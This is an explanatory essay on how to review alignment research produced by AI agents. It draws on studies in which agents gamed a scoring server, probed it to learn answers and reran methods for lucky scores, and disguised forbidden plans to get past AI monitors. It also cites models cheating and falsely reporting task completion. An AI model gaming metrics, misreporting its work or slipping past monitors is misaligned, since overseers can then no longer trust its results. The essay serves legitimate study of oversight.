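# Devil's advocates, red teams and outside-field reviewers for AI-produced alignment research

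## What AI-produced alignment research is and why ordinary review may fail

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers measure failures such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), look for training methods that reduce them, examine how models work internally, and gather evidence on whether a new model is safe to release. Until recently, people did almost all of this work. AI agents, models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment and write up the result. Automated alignment research is alignment research done mostly by these agents.

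Someone still has to decide whether to believe the findings. In most sciences that is a referee, a researcher from the same field who reads the paper and judges whether its conclusions follow. Three common proposals for strengthening this review are to assign someone to argue against the work, to have a team attack it, and to bring in reviewers from distant fields. Whether any of them would help depends on what errors AI agents make and why a competent referee might miss them.

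### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a fairly concrete example of such work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that stands in for one people may face in the future, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model takes the place of the human and labels examples, in this case by picking the better of two chat responses, but it often picks wrongly. Using only those labels, the agents must find a way to train a larger model that performs better than the small one.

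The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered". Let W be the accuracy of the weak teacher, S the accuracy of the strong model after training under that teacher, and C the accuracy the strong model reaches after training on correct labels. Then

performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W).

A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. If the teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time with correct labels, a strong model that reached 75 per cent with the teacher's labels would score 0.75.

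Wen and colleagues ran nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. Each had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings, a store for code, and access to a remote server that scored any set of predictions. Each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, then chose its own ideas and experiments. The agents reached a score of 0.97 in five days, working over 800 cumulative hours at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23.

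That comparison somewhat favors the agents. The humans were tuning existing methods and spent fourteen person-days, while the agents spent 800 agent-hours. The agents could also submit to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test data. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds that the researchers chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

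The result also generalised unevenly. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on a set of mathematics problems and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made matters worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect a fault in their own adaptation of the method, but they also observe that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data at hand. Accounts differ on which method was tested. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's news report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this, but the technical report identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78. If the technical report is right,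 the 0.97 method was never tested in production.

Reviewers can learn the most from how the agents gamed the score. On the mathematics data, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the code data, agents wrote tests, ran the programs and saw which ones worked. Some agents tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest and built the next round on it. The scoring server also revealed correct answers, because an agent could change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score rose or fell. Agents did this for the five examples they were least certain about.

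Wen and colleagues write that "none of the authors predicted these hacks," and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions helped only at extreme limits, around ten in hundreds of hours. The team disqualified the entries it knew had used hacks. As a standard safeguard, researchers often test a method on a different kind of data from what it was developed on, expecting tricks to fail there. On mathematics and code the tricks still worked, presumably because the harder problems had the same quirks as the easier ones.

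### Agents against 28 researchers

By August 2026 the agents were working on less artificial problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned each of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had up to 48 hours to devise training methods that improved a small model's results on three to five public benchmarks (standard tests) for that failure. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count. The researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents to check whether a fix generalised. On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

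For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the humans never saw a result and could not revise, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore biased upward. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on average, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

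This time the experimenters added more checks. Before seeing any results, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and AI monitors compared that paper with the code and looked for breaches of the rules. After the runs, another monitor read the complete records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data built to imitate a benchmark. In eight, the agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer by describing it as something harmless. Some cases fall into more than one category. None of the 39 became a method reported in the study, though Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

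They consider this kind of research relatively safe to automate because benchmarks set in advance measure whether a fix works. They do not make the same claim about research without such a measure.

### Why errors may get past a referee

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, set aside the possibility that AI agents sabotage alignment research on purpose. They argue that agents with no such intention could still produce a body of research that persuades everyone a dangerous system is safe.

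Alignment research must eventually help someone estimate how likely it is that the next model is "scheming", that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment. Producing it involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task must meet both conditions to count as hard to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people judge such pictures well, so that task is easy to supervise. Deciding what a laboratory honesty test implies about a powerful model in the world is hard to supervise. Researchers can't safely release the model to see whether it does harm, so they study stand-ins and then judge how much they can infer from them.

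If people judge such questions badly, agents that learn from human judgements will pick up the same faults, and human reviewers will tend to overlook them. Other sciences correct bad judgements through repeated testing and revision. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light waves, and they eventually gave up the idea in response to experiments and new theory. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can count on this process, because an over-optimistic assessment may lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

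Much of this would also hold for human research, but they give five reasons to think errors in agents' work will be harder to spot.

Optimisation pressure bears most directly on refereeing. Developers train models partly on human approval, so training tends to remove the errors that human judges notice and leave the ones they miss. A referee who resembles those judges is poorly placed to find the errors that remain. Agents may also make alien mistakes, which no human colleague would make and which reviewers therefore do not look for. For instance, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested for scheming. The tricks in Wen's experiment are somewhat similar, in that nobody had predicted them but they are easy to understand afterwards.

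Ordinary review may also fail because agents that share their weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), data and training process are likely to make correlated errors, more so than a group of human researchers. There is some evidence that agents' ideas converge. When Wen and colleagues started their agents without separate directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, and 98 per cent of the methods against sycophancy that Chen and colleagues collected rested on one published technique. Agents with similar ideas don't necessarily make the same errors, but they are more likely to. A large volume of studies makes the problem worse because it hides more dependencies between them and leaves reviewers less time to read each one.

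The last reason is that methods for controlling systems far more capable than people may rest on arguments that no human can follow. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect methods to become harder to check if developers reward only results.

This case rests on argument rather than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat 45 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they do not measure whether referees miss it, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

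Errors can also occur at two levels. An output-level failure is a mistake in a single piece of research. An aggregation-level failure is a mistake in combining many pieces, and it can happen even if every piece is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, the risk looks small. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, they all fail together and the true risk is much higher than estimated. A referee who reviewed the papers one at a time could pass all ten without making a mistake. Asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment would then rely on the agent's choice.

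Sensible readers may partly protect themselves from false confidence by discounting AI-produced work, since they know that some of it is wrong and cannot tell which part. A thousand papers might then move opinion about as far as a handful of human ones, and the result would be more waste than false confidence. But to choose the discount well, readers would need to know how many errors survive review and how strongly those errors are correlated, and both are uncertain.

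### Judging the work and judging its author

When people referee each other's work, they also rely on knowledge that is not in the paper. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes evaluation that focuses on an output from evaluation that focuses on the process behind it. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims, or by looking into the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most real judgements mix the two. For example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a good story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

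In Carlsmith's other example, which is closer to research, a manager's code review may be good enough to catch accidental bugs but too weak to catch bugs that an employee has hidden. The review still works if the manager has good reason to think the employee is hiding nothing. Scientists usually have good reason to think this of their colleagues, whom they know to be mostly trying to get things right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI agent, so reading the same paper just as carefully gives less assurance. The cheating that Chen's team found is an example. A reviewer may not be able to tell from the write-up of a winning method that the agent reran it until it scored well, but can see this in the record of the agent's work.

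Carlsmith is nonetheless more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues. Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. Carlsmith worries mainly about conceptual research, which people can test only by thinking and arguing, and where their record is weak. Bowkis and colleagues would answer that tasks that look clear-cut involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to test for and how to read a transcript. They disagree with Carlsmith about how much of the research depends on such judgements. Their views on the safety assessment itself are closer, since Carlsmith also considers it at least partly conceptual.

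### Three remedies

An assigned devil's advocate is told to argue against a conclusion, whatever they believe. A referee who finds a paper convincing will say so and stop, but the advocate has to keep looking for objections. This ought to be useful if training has shaped the paper to win approval. However, the role doesn't give the advocate any knowledge that the referee lacked, or the conviction of a genuine dissenter, who argues against a conclusion because they think it is wrong.

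A red team attacks a piece of work to find how it fails, rather than weighing its merits. A referee mostly reads, while a red team would rerun the code, try the method on fresh data and ask how the score could rise without any progress on the problem. Asking that last question exposes every trick in Wen's experiment. A rival team gets the same evidence and writes a competing assessment. At least in principle, that suits aggregation-level failures, where there may be no faulty paper to attack.

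An outside-field reviewer is trained in a different discipline from that of the work. Such a reviewer may catch errors that fall in a shared blind spot, meaning a kind of error that all reviewers of one type miss, so that adding more of them helps little. Some outsiders are method specialists, experts in a technique the work uses. A statistician needs no background in alignment to object to a headline figure that is the best of 150 noisy scores. But outsiders may also know too little about the field to judge the work. Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with the task broken into small parts and AI systems debating the relevant points for them.

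AI models could fill any of these roles, but a reviewing model may share the faults of the model that did the research. And if an argument is beyond human understanding, human reviewers cannot check it, however they are organized.

Bowkis and colleagues consider choosing and training judges more carefully, building better review tools, and using structured deliberation or adversarial review, but conclude that such measures are "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They give only this general reason and do not support it with a trial. They also discuss splitting hard judgements into easier ones, and training agents on tasks people can check in the hope that the skill carries over, but find unsolved problems with both. Their conclusion about human review concerns whether better judgement could provide a good enough signal for training agents on hard-to-supervise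 tasks. A review of finished work may fall well short of that standard and still catch important errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could measure how many. A red team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, a second team would look for them with the help of other agents, and the organisers would record which errors escape under each review process.

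## Deciding what the review must find and how to measure it

An organiser who recruits reviewers before deciding what they should find may choose people who cannot find the errors that matter. For example, an expert on deceptive models may read a paper closely and never learn that its best result was the luckiest of fifty runs. A programmer can find a bug without knowing any alignment theory. Errors in AI-produced alignment research fall roughly into five classes, and finding each requires different knowledge or access.

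### Five classes of error

The most ordinary faults are in code or calculation. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve AI-run experiments failed in execution and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. To find such faults, a reviewer needs the code, the results files and enough programming skill to use them. *Beyond the Text* (2026) distinguishes mismatches between a paper and its code that anyone can see by reading the files from those that appear only when someone runs the program. Wrong numbers can be hard to spot even with the files open. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of nine research agents, found that most of the unsupported numbers in their papers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Such a number will appear in the files, so the reviewer has to check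 that it comes from the result it is supposed to describe.

A gamed metric is a score that rises without any progress on the underlying problem, as with the tricks Wen's agents used. The code may work and the score may be accurate, so a reviewer also needs to know how the scoring works and how many attempts the agent made, and has to think like someone trying to beat the test. The gaming need not be deliberate. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied how two automated research systems choose which of five candidate experiments to report. Good practice is to choose using training and validation data and keep the test data for one final check. The researchers reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. One system, The AI Scientist v2, had never picked that candidate before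 the change. Afterwards it did so in 49 per cent of 200 trials, and a reader of the finished paper would see only the good score.

Readers can't see what evidence a paper has left out. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in the test data, so a method tested properly should not have scored much above 80 or 70 per cent respectively. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and three of those runs reported 100 per cent accuracy. Some of the papers did not mention the change. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers without human help, and notes that such departures are hard to detect afterwards because the same agent runs the experiments and reports on them. A reviewer therefore needs the plan the agent wrote before it had any results, and a list of all its runs,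 kept where the agent could not edit it. AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 known errors into psychology papers, and the seven that every system missed were all deletions.

A wrong inference from a test to real behaviour can survive all of these checks. Suppose an agent's training method makes a small model lie less on several benchmarks, including one the agent never saw. Even if the code is correct, the score is honestly reported and the record is complete, a larger model may still not lie less when people rely on it. Logs can't settle whether it will, so a reviewer needs to know how models behave outside tests, or know from another field, such as psychological testing, how a test can fail to measure the trait it is named after.

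The remaining class, aggregation-level failures, occurs when someone counts results as independent and they are not. To see this error, a reviewer needs the whole collection of papers and a list of the models, data and assumptions behind each result. Comparing the papers in pairs may not be enough, because a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated, as Bowkis and colleagues note.

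A reviewer can become much more accurate just by seeing a project's logs and code as well as its paper. Luo and colleagues had an AI model audit automated research projects for four faults. They tested it on 200 projects per fault, half of which had the fault. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time when it saw only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74 per cent of the time when it also saw the logs and code. In the table, false alarms are the share of sound projects that the auditor wrongly flagged.

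| Fault | Found, paper only | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, paper only | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

The researchers told the auditor which fault to look for and inserted some of the faults by hand, so a reviewer who isn't told what to look for might do worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites somewhat higher figures, 53.7 and 81.5 per cent, from a 2026 version of the audit. The four faults don't include wrong inferences about real behaviour or mistakes in combining papers, and logs would presumably help less with those.

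### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

Even if every reviewer has the right files, some errors may fall in a shared blind spot. Let b be the share of all errors that no reviewer of a given type can see, and let d be the chance that one such reviewer finds any other error. If n reviewers of this type work independently, the share of errors they all miss is

b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n.

Extra reviewers shrink the second part but do not change b. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.5, one reviewer misses 60 per cent of the errors, two together miss 40 per cent, three miss 30 per cent and four miss 25 per cent. Eight would still miss slightly more than 20 per cent.

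Suppose a different reviewer replaces one of the four and finds 30 per cent of all errors, independently of what the others find. The remaining three miss 30 per cent of errors and the newcomer misses 70 per cent of those, so the panel misses 0.30 × 0.70 = 21 per cent. The newcomer is the weakest reviewer on the panel, since each of the others finds 40 per cent of all errors alone, but the panel still improves because the newcomer finds some errors that the other three never would.

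This gain is fairly easy to lose. Without a shared blind spot, four similar reviewers would miss 6 per cent of errors and the mixed panel 9 per cent. If the other numbers stay the same, b has to exceed about 8 per cent before the swap helps. On a panel of two, the swap raises the share missed from 40 to 42 per cent, because losing a stronger reviewer matters more on a small panel. On a panel of four, the newcomer only has to find more than a sixth of all errors for the swap to help.

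Most of the gain depends on the newcomer finding errors independently of the other reviewers. Suppose the newcomer still finds 30 per cent of all errors but has the same blind spot as everyone else. The panel then misses 26 per cent, slightly more than before the swap. If the newcomer instead finds every error in the others' blind spot and only a few elsewhere, the panel misses 9 per cent. For the panel to do as well as it did before the swap, the newcomer must find one in fourteen of the errors that the others cannot see. When judging a candidate from outside the field, whether they find any of the errors that the others cannot see therefore matters more than how many errors they find in total.

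The formula also assumes that all visible errors are equally easy to find. Suppose reviewers found half of them 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. The average detection rate would still be 0.5, but four similar reviewers would miss 46 per cent of all errors rather than 25 per cent. The mixed panel would miss 34 per cent, so the newcomer would be worth more. The formula counts a mislabelled chart and a fatal flaw as one error each, and ignores the time people spend on false alarms.

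These values of b and d are only illustrative, but there are measurements for panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. That suggests a b of about 5 per cent for this panel. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the 51 may be questions with disputable answers rather than blind spots.

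Kohli also calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. With r = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size with the same average correlation would be worth no more than about 2.6.

Choosing models from different companies may not provide a reviewer whose errors differ as much as the arithmetic requires. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that leading models from different developers shared errors about as much as models from one developer, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.40. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, so the evidence is mixed. Both studies found that more accurate models tend to share more errors.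 When Hossain and colleagues mixed six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the leading models alone. But on the same questions, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for three leading models from different companies. As with the panel of two, the added independence did not make up for the weaker members' lower accuracy.

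### Planted errors, detection rates and false alarms

To estimate b and d for a real review, the organiser needs some known errors. One way to get them is to plant errors in a finished piece of work and keep a list of them. The detection rate is the share of these planted errors that the reviewers report.

Researchers tested human referees with planted errors long before they tested AI ones. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal asked 607 referees to review medical papers with nine major errors added. They found 2.6 on average. *The Peer Review Process* recounts a 1998 test by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no referee found more than five of eight errors. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) write that referees in such trials usually find between a quarter and a third of the errors, and that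 training them helped little.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, in *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), applied the method to papers about AI, a subject much closer to alignment. They built a checker in which one instance of OpenAI's GPT-5 looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, broken proofs or a table that contradicts the text, and another discards doubtful findings. To measure its detection rate, they took five published papers that members of the team had co-written, made three copies of each, and planted six mistakes in every copy. The checker found 60 per cent of the 90 mistakes, averaged over three runs. It did best on formulas, at 67 per cent, and worst on cross-references, at 54 per cent.

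Planted errors are less useful for measuring false alarms, because a complaint that is not on the organiser's list may concern a real mistake that was already in the paper. Someone has to judge each such complaint. Bianchi and colleagues therefore examined all 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 published papers. They confirmed 263, or 83 per cent, and the other 53 were false alarms. Some came from unusual notation, and others from errors in the software that converted pages to text, such as a dropped square root sign that made a correct formula look wrong.

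Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human judges considered 86 of them serious enough to affect the results or mislead readers, the checker considered 76 serious, and they agreed on 62. One of the most serious, which the team verified, invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results. An organiser who reports only the total number of mistakes would count that one the same as a wrong figure number.

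Neither rate carries over directly to a review of alignment research. The 60 per cent detection rate came from 90 planted errors, which leaves a margin of chance error of about ten percentage points either side. With 20 errors, the margin would be about twenty points. In the false-alarm test, the checker reported at least one potentially serious mistake in all 60 papers, and the people who built the checker also judged its reports. They had told it not to comment on the design of experiments, so the result applies mainly to faults in calculation and leaves the other four classes almost untested. Detection can vary greatly by class. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), an automated auditor found from 22 to 100 per cent of planted errors, depending on their kind.

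False alarms also need a careful definition, because reported rates can measure different things. For Bianchi's checker, 17 per cent of the mistakes it reported were false. The auditor that Luo and colleagues gave logs and code had an overall false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, which is the share of sound projects that it flagged. If faults are rare, such a rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have a fault. An auditor with those error rates would flag about 78 of them, but also 270 of the 900 sound projects, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. Reviewers can also mistake a failure to confirm a claim for a sign that it is wrong. *Beyond fabrication* reports that most of the claims its automatic checker could not certify were traceable.

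People who plant errors to test reviewers can plant only the errors they can imagine, and nobody on Wen's team had predicted their agents' tricks. If the organiser and the reviewers share a blind spot, the measured detection rate will be too high. It would probably help to copy some errors from real cases, such as the repeated runs and disguised plans that Chen's team confirmed, and to have someone outside the reviewers' field choose others. Giving the same planted errors to many reviewers also helps distinguish blind spots from bad luck. With d = 0.5, ten reviewers would all miss a visible error about one time in a thousand, so an error that all ten miss is almost certainly in their blind spot.

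The hidden-error experiment that Bowkis and colleagues propose would test a whole review process with planted errors. Such a test is difficult for wrong inferences because the organiser has to know the right answer. The organiser could get around this by using questions that a specialist can settle but the reviewers would find hard, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest for experiments on supervision.

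### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers' findings can also give a rough idea of how many errors remain, without any planting. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, then 15 is half the total, and there are 30 in all. Together the two have found 25, which leaves about five that neither saw. In general, if the reviewers find A and B errors with C in common, the estimated total is

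A × B / C.

The method comes from ecology, where people estimate an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered, and *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) lists it among the most common measures of a code inspection.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, and the reviewers' two lists cannot reveal this. Errors that neither reviewer can see do not enter A, B or C, so the formula estimates only the visible ones. If there are N errors in all and neither reviewer can see a fraction b of them, the estimate tends towards N(1 − b), however skilled the reviewers are. With b = 0.2, an estimate of 30 means a true total of about 37 or 38, so both reviewers missed 12 or 13 errors, not the five the formula implies.

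Errors that are hard but not impossible to see have a similar effect. If there are 100 visible errors, and each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 50 easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of finding each of 50 hard ones, each reviewer finds about 50. Because they mostly find the same easy errors, about 41 are in common, and the estimate is 61 instead of 100. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate versions that allow for errors that differ in difficulty and reviewers who differ in ability. They still cannot count errors that no reviewer had any chance of finding.

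Using reviewers from different fields can instead make the estimate too high, because a statistician and an alignment researcher who look for different things will find few of the same errors. With six errors in common instead of ten, the estimate in the example would be 50. With none in common, the formula gives no estimate, a problem that arose in the collaboration described in *Context Engineering* (2026). False alarms also inflate the estimate. If five of the first reviewer's 20 errors turned out not to be errors, and none of those five were on the other list, the estimate would drop from 30 to between 22 and 23. The organiser therefore has to check the findings before applying the formula, and keep the reviewers from comparing notes until both have submitted their lists.

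When two reviewers come from the same field, the estimate is best read as a minimum. A reviewer of a different type can test it. Suppose the first two have found 25 of an estimated 30 errors, and the third reviewer then finds eight more that prove to be real. The estimate was too low, and one likely reason is that the first two share a blind spot.

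## Assigning a devil's advocate or a set procedure

An organiser who suspects a shared blind spot can give an existing reviewer different instructions, which is easier than recruiting someone new. Intelligence agencies have experimented with this for about fifty years. Their analysts have much the same difficulty as referees of alignment research. They have to use incomplete evidence to judge something they cannot inspect, such as whether a foreign leader intends to start a war. Their closest colleagues have read the same reports and tend to reach the same conclusion. Sometimes a manager appoints a devil's advocate, but more often the analysts follow a structured analytic technique, a written step-by-step procedure for exposing and testing their own reasoning.

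The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) collects the US government's main techniques. The US Army's *RT Handbook v6*, a red-team manual, reproduces many of them.

### Building the case against a conclusion

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where an official had to collect every argument against a candidate for sainthood.

The summary *Devil's Advocacy* sets out the analysts' version. The advocate first writes down the judgement that most colleagues accept, the assumptions behind it and the evidence for it. The advocate then picks the assumptions that look easiest to attack, including unstated ones, and searches the evidence for doubtful sources, gaps and signs of deception. After that, the advocate gathers evidence that could support a contrary conclusion and argues for that conclusion as rigorously as possible. A weak case does harm, because colleagues can easily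 refute it and the original judgement then looks stronger than it is.

The Army handbook uses a simpler method, adapted from a book by Morgan Jones. The advocate tries to prove the opposite of the claim, first from the evidence its supporters used and then from new evidence. An advocate who has only an AI agent's finished paper can do only the first step. The second requires the code and enough computing time to run experiments that the agent did not run.

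The exercise may leave the group more certain of its judgement, show that parts of it need further work, or reveal flaws serious enough to change it. If the advocate finds nothing, the group should gain confidence only to the extent that the advocate could have found a flaw, and an advocate with the same training as everyone else may not have been able to. *Devil's Advocacy* lists reaffirming a group's confidence among the reasons for a manager to use the technique, but a manager who wants reassurance about a model's safety could get it this way without learning anything about the model.

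### Checking the assumptions behind one claim

In a key assumptions check, the people who made a judgement examine it themselves. According to *RT Handbook v6*, an analyst or a small team can do this in an hour or two, ideally at the start of a project and again before settling on a conclusion. They write the conclusion where everyone can see it, then list every premise, stated or not, that must hold for it to be valid. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and whether it is true under all conditions. They then cut the list to the essential premises and note what information would undermine each one.

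Suppose an AI agent trains a small model on examples of honest answers. The agent reports that the training cut deceptive answers from 20 to 4 per cent on a test the small model never saw, and concludes that the same training will make the company's next large model less deceptive in ordinary use. A check of this claim might produce the following list.

| Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|
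| The scoring program recognises deceptive answers | People who don't know the scores read 200 answers and find deception in many that passed |
| 4 per cent is a typical result | The logs show 30 training runs, and new runs of the same method average 18 per cent |
| The training data contained nothing from the hidden test | A search finds near-copies of the test questions, and the improvement disappears without them |
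| The model lies less, and does not merely answer less | Refusals and vague answers rose by about as much as deceptive answers fell |
| The model did not recognise the test | The rate climbs back when the same questions arrive as ordinary messages |
| A large model responds to the training as a small one does | The improvement shrinks to nothing across three models of increasing size |
| Later training leaves the improvement intact | The rate returns to 20 per cent after the company's usual further training |
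| Deception on the test has the same causes as deception in use | The trained model deceives as often as the untrained one in long tasks where lying would help it succeed |

A first draft of the list would probably also include premises that the claim doesn't need. For example, the team might have assumed that people wrote the honest examples. It should remove that premise, because the training might work just as well with examples written by a model.

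Most of the tests in the right-hand column take fairly little effort, and a reviewer could ask for them before reading further. The test in the last row makes the doubt about real use specific but doesn't remove it, because a long artificial task is still a test. If the trained model behaves well on it, somebody has to judge again how far the result carries over to real use.

It also depends on the team thinking of the right premises. According to the handbook, hidden assumptions are among the hardest things for an analyst to identify, because people often hold them unconsciously. A team that would never give a scheming test a revealing file name may not think to list the assumption that the agent didn't give it one.

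A related Army method could help with aggregation-level failures. For every task in a military plan, the red team lists the doubtful assumptions, the conditions the task depends on and its likely knock-on effects, then counts how often each one occurs across the plan. In the handbook's example, a condition that 15 of 20 tasks depend on is significant, even if it looks minor in any one of them. An organiser could tabulate a collection of papers in the same way and might find that nine out of ten depend on the assumption that the model did not recognise the test. The wording has to be uniform, because a spreadsheet would count an enemy who "changes tactics" and one who "adjusts his tactics" as two separate ideas. AI agents that describe one assumption in ten different ways would cause the same problem.

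### Setting explanations against each other

The analysis of competing hypotheses begins with several explanations instead of one. Its purpose is to stop people from settling on the first explanation that fits and then counting everything compatible with it as support. The handbook's steps come down to these:

1. Bring together analysts with different perspectives and list all the reasonable hypotheses.
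2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including those that bear on only one hypothesis.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark each item as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and add new ones if the evidence suggests them.
5. Try to disprove hypotheses rather than prove one, and count the items inconsistent with each.
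6. Check whether the result would change if a few crucial items turned out to be wrong or deceptive.
7. Ask what evidence ought to exist if a hypothesis were true, and whether anyone has seen it.
8. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the weaker ones, and decide which future observations would change the ranking.

Here is a small matrix for the same invented claim, with some further results that a reviewer might have obtained.

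| Evidence | The model is more honest | The model recognises the test | The model avoids answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers fell to 4 per cent on the hidden test | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Refusals and vague answers did not rise | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The rate returned to 15 per cent when the questions arrived as ordinary messages | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

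The agent's headline result fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them. A referee who read only the paper might easily take it as strong support for the first. The other two results do help to separate the three explanations. The explanation with the fewest marks against it is that the model recognises the test.

Counting marks, however, can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the reviewer reworded the questions in three ways and entered each version as a separate row. The honest-model hypothesis would have three marks against it, but if the same faulty scoring program produced all of them, they are one piece of evidence. The sixth step might catch this if the analysts ask what would happen without the scoring program, but not if they only test the rows one at a time.

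### Colby's plan after the October 1973 war

On 6 October 1973, the day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, a CIA bulletin still judged that neither side seemed intent on starting a war. About a month earlier, William Colby had become Director of Central Intelligence, heading the CIA and overseeing the other intelligence agencies. That autumn he told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the agencies' analysis had failed and that they needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus."

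Colby's staff began experimenting at once. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, and by November the staff had tried an advocate three times. Graham also suggested that an advocate could write an artificial dissent to estimates the agencies had approved unanimously year after year, and attach it as a clearly labeled annex.

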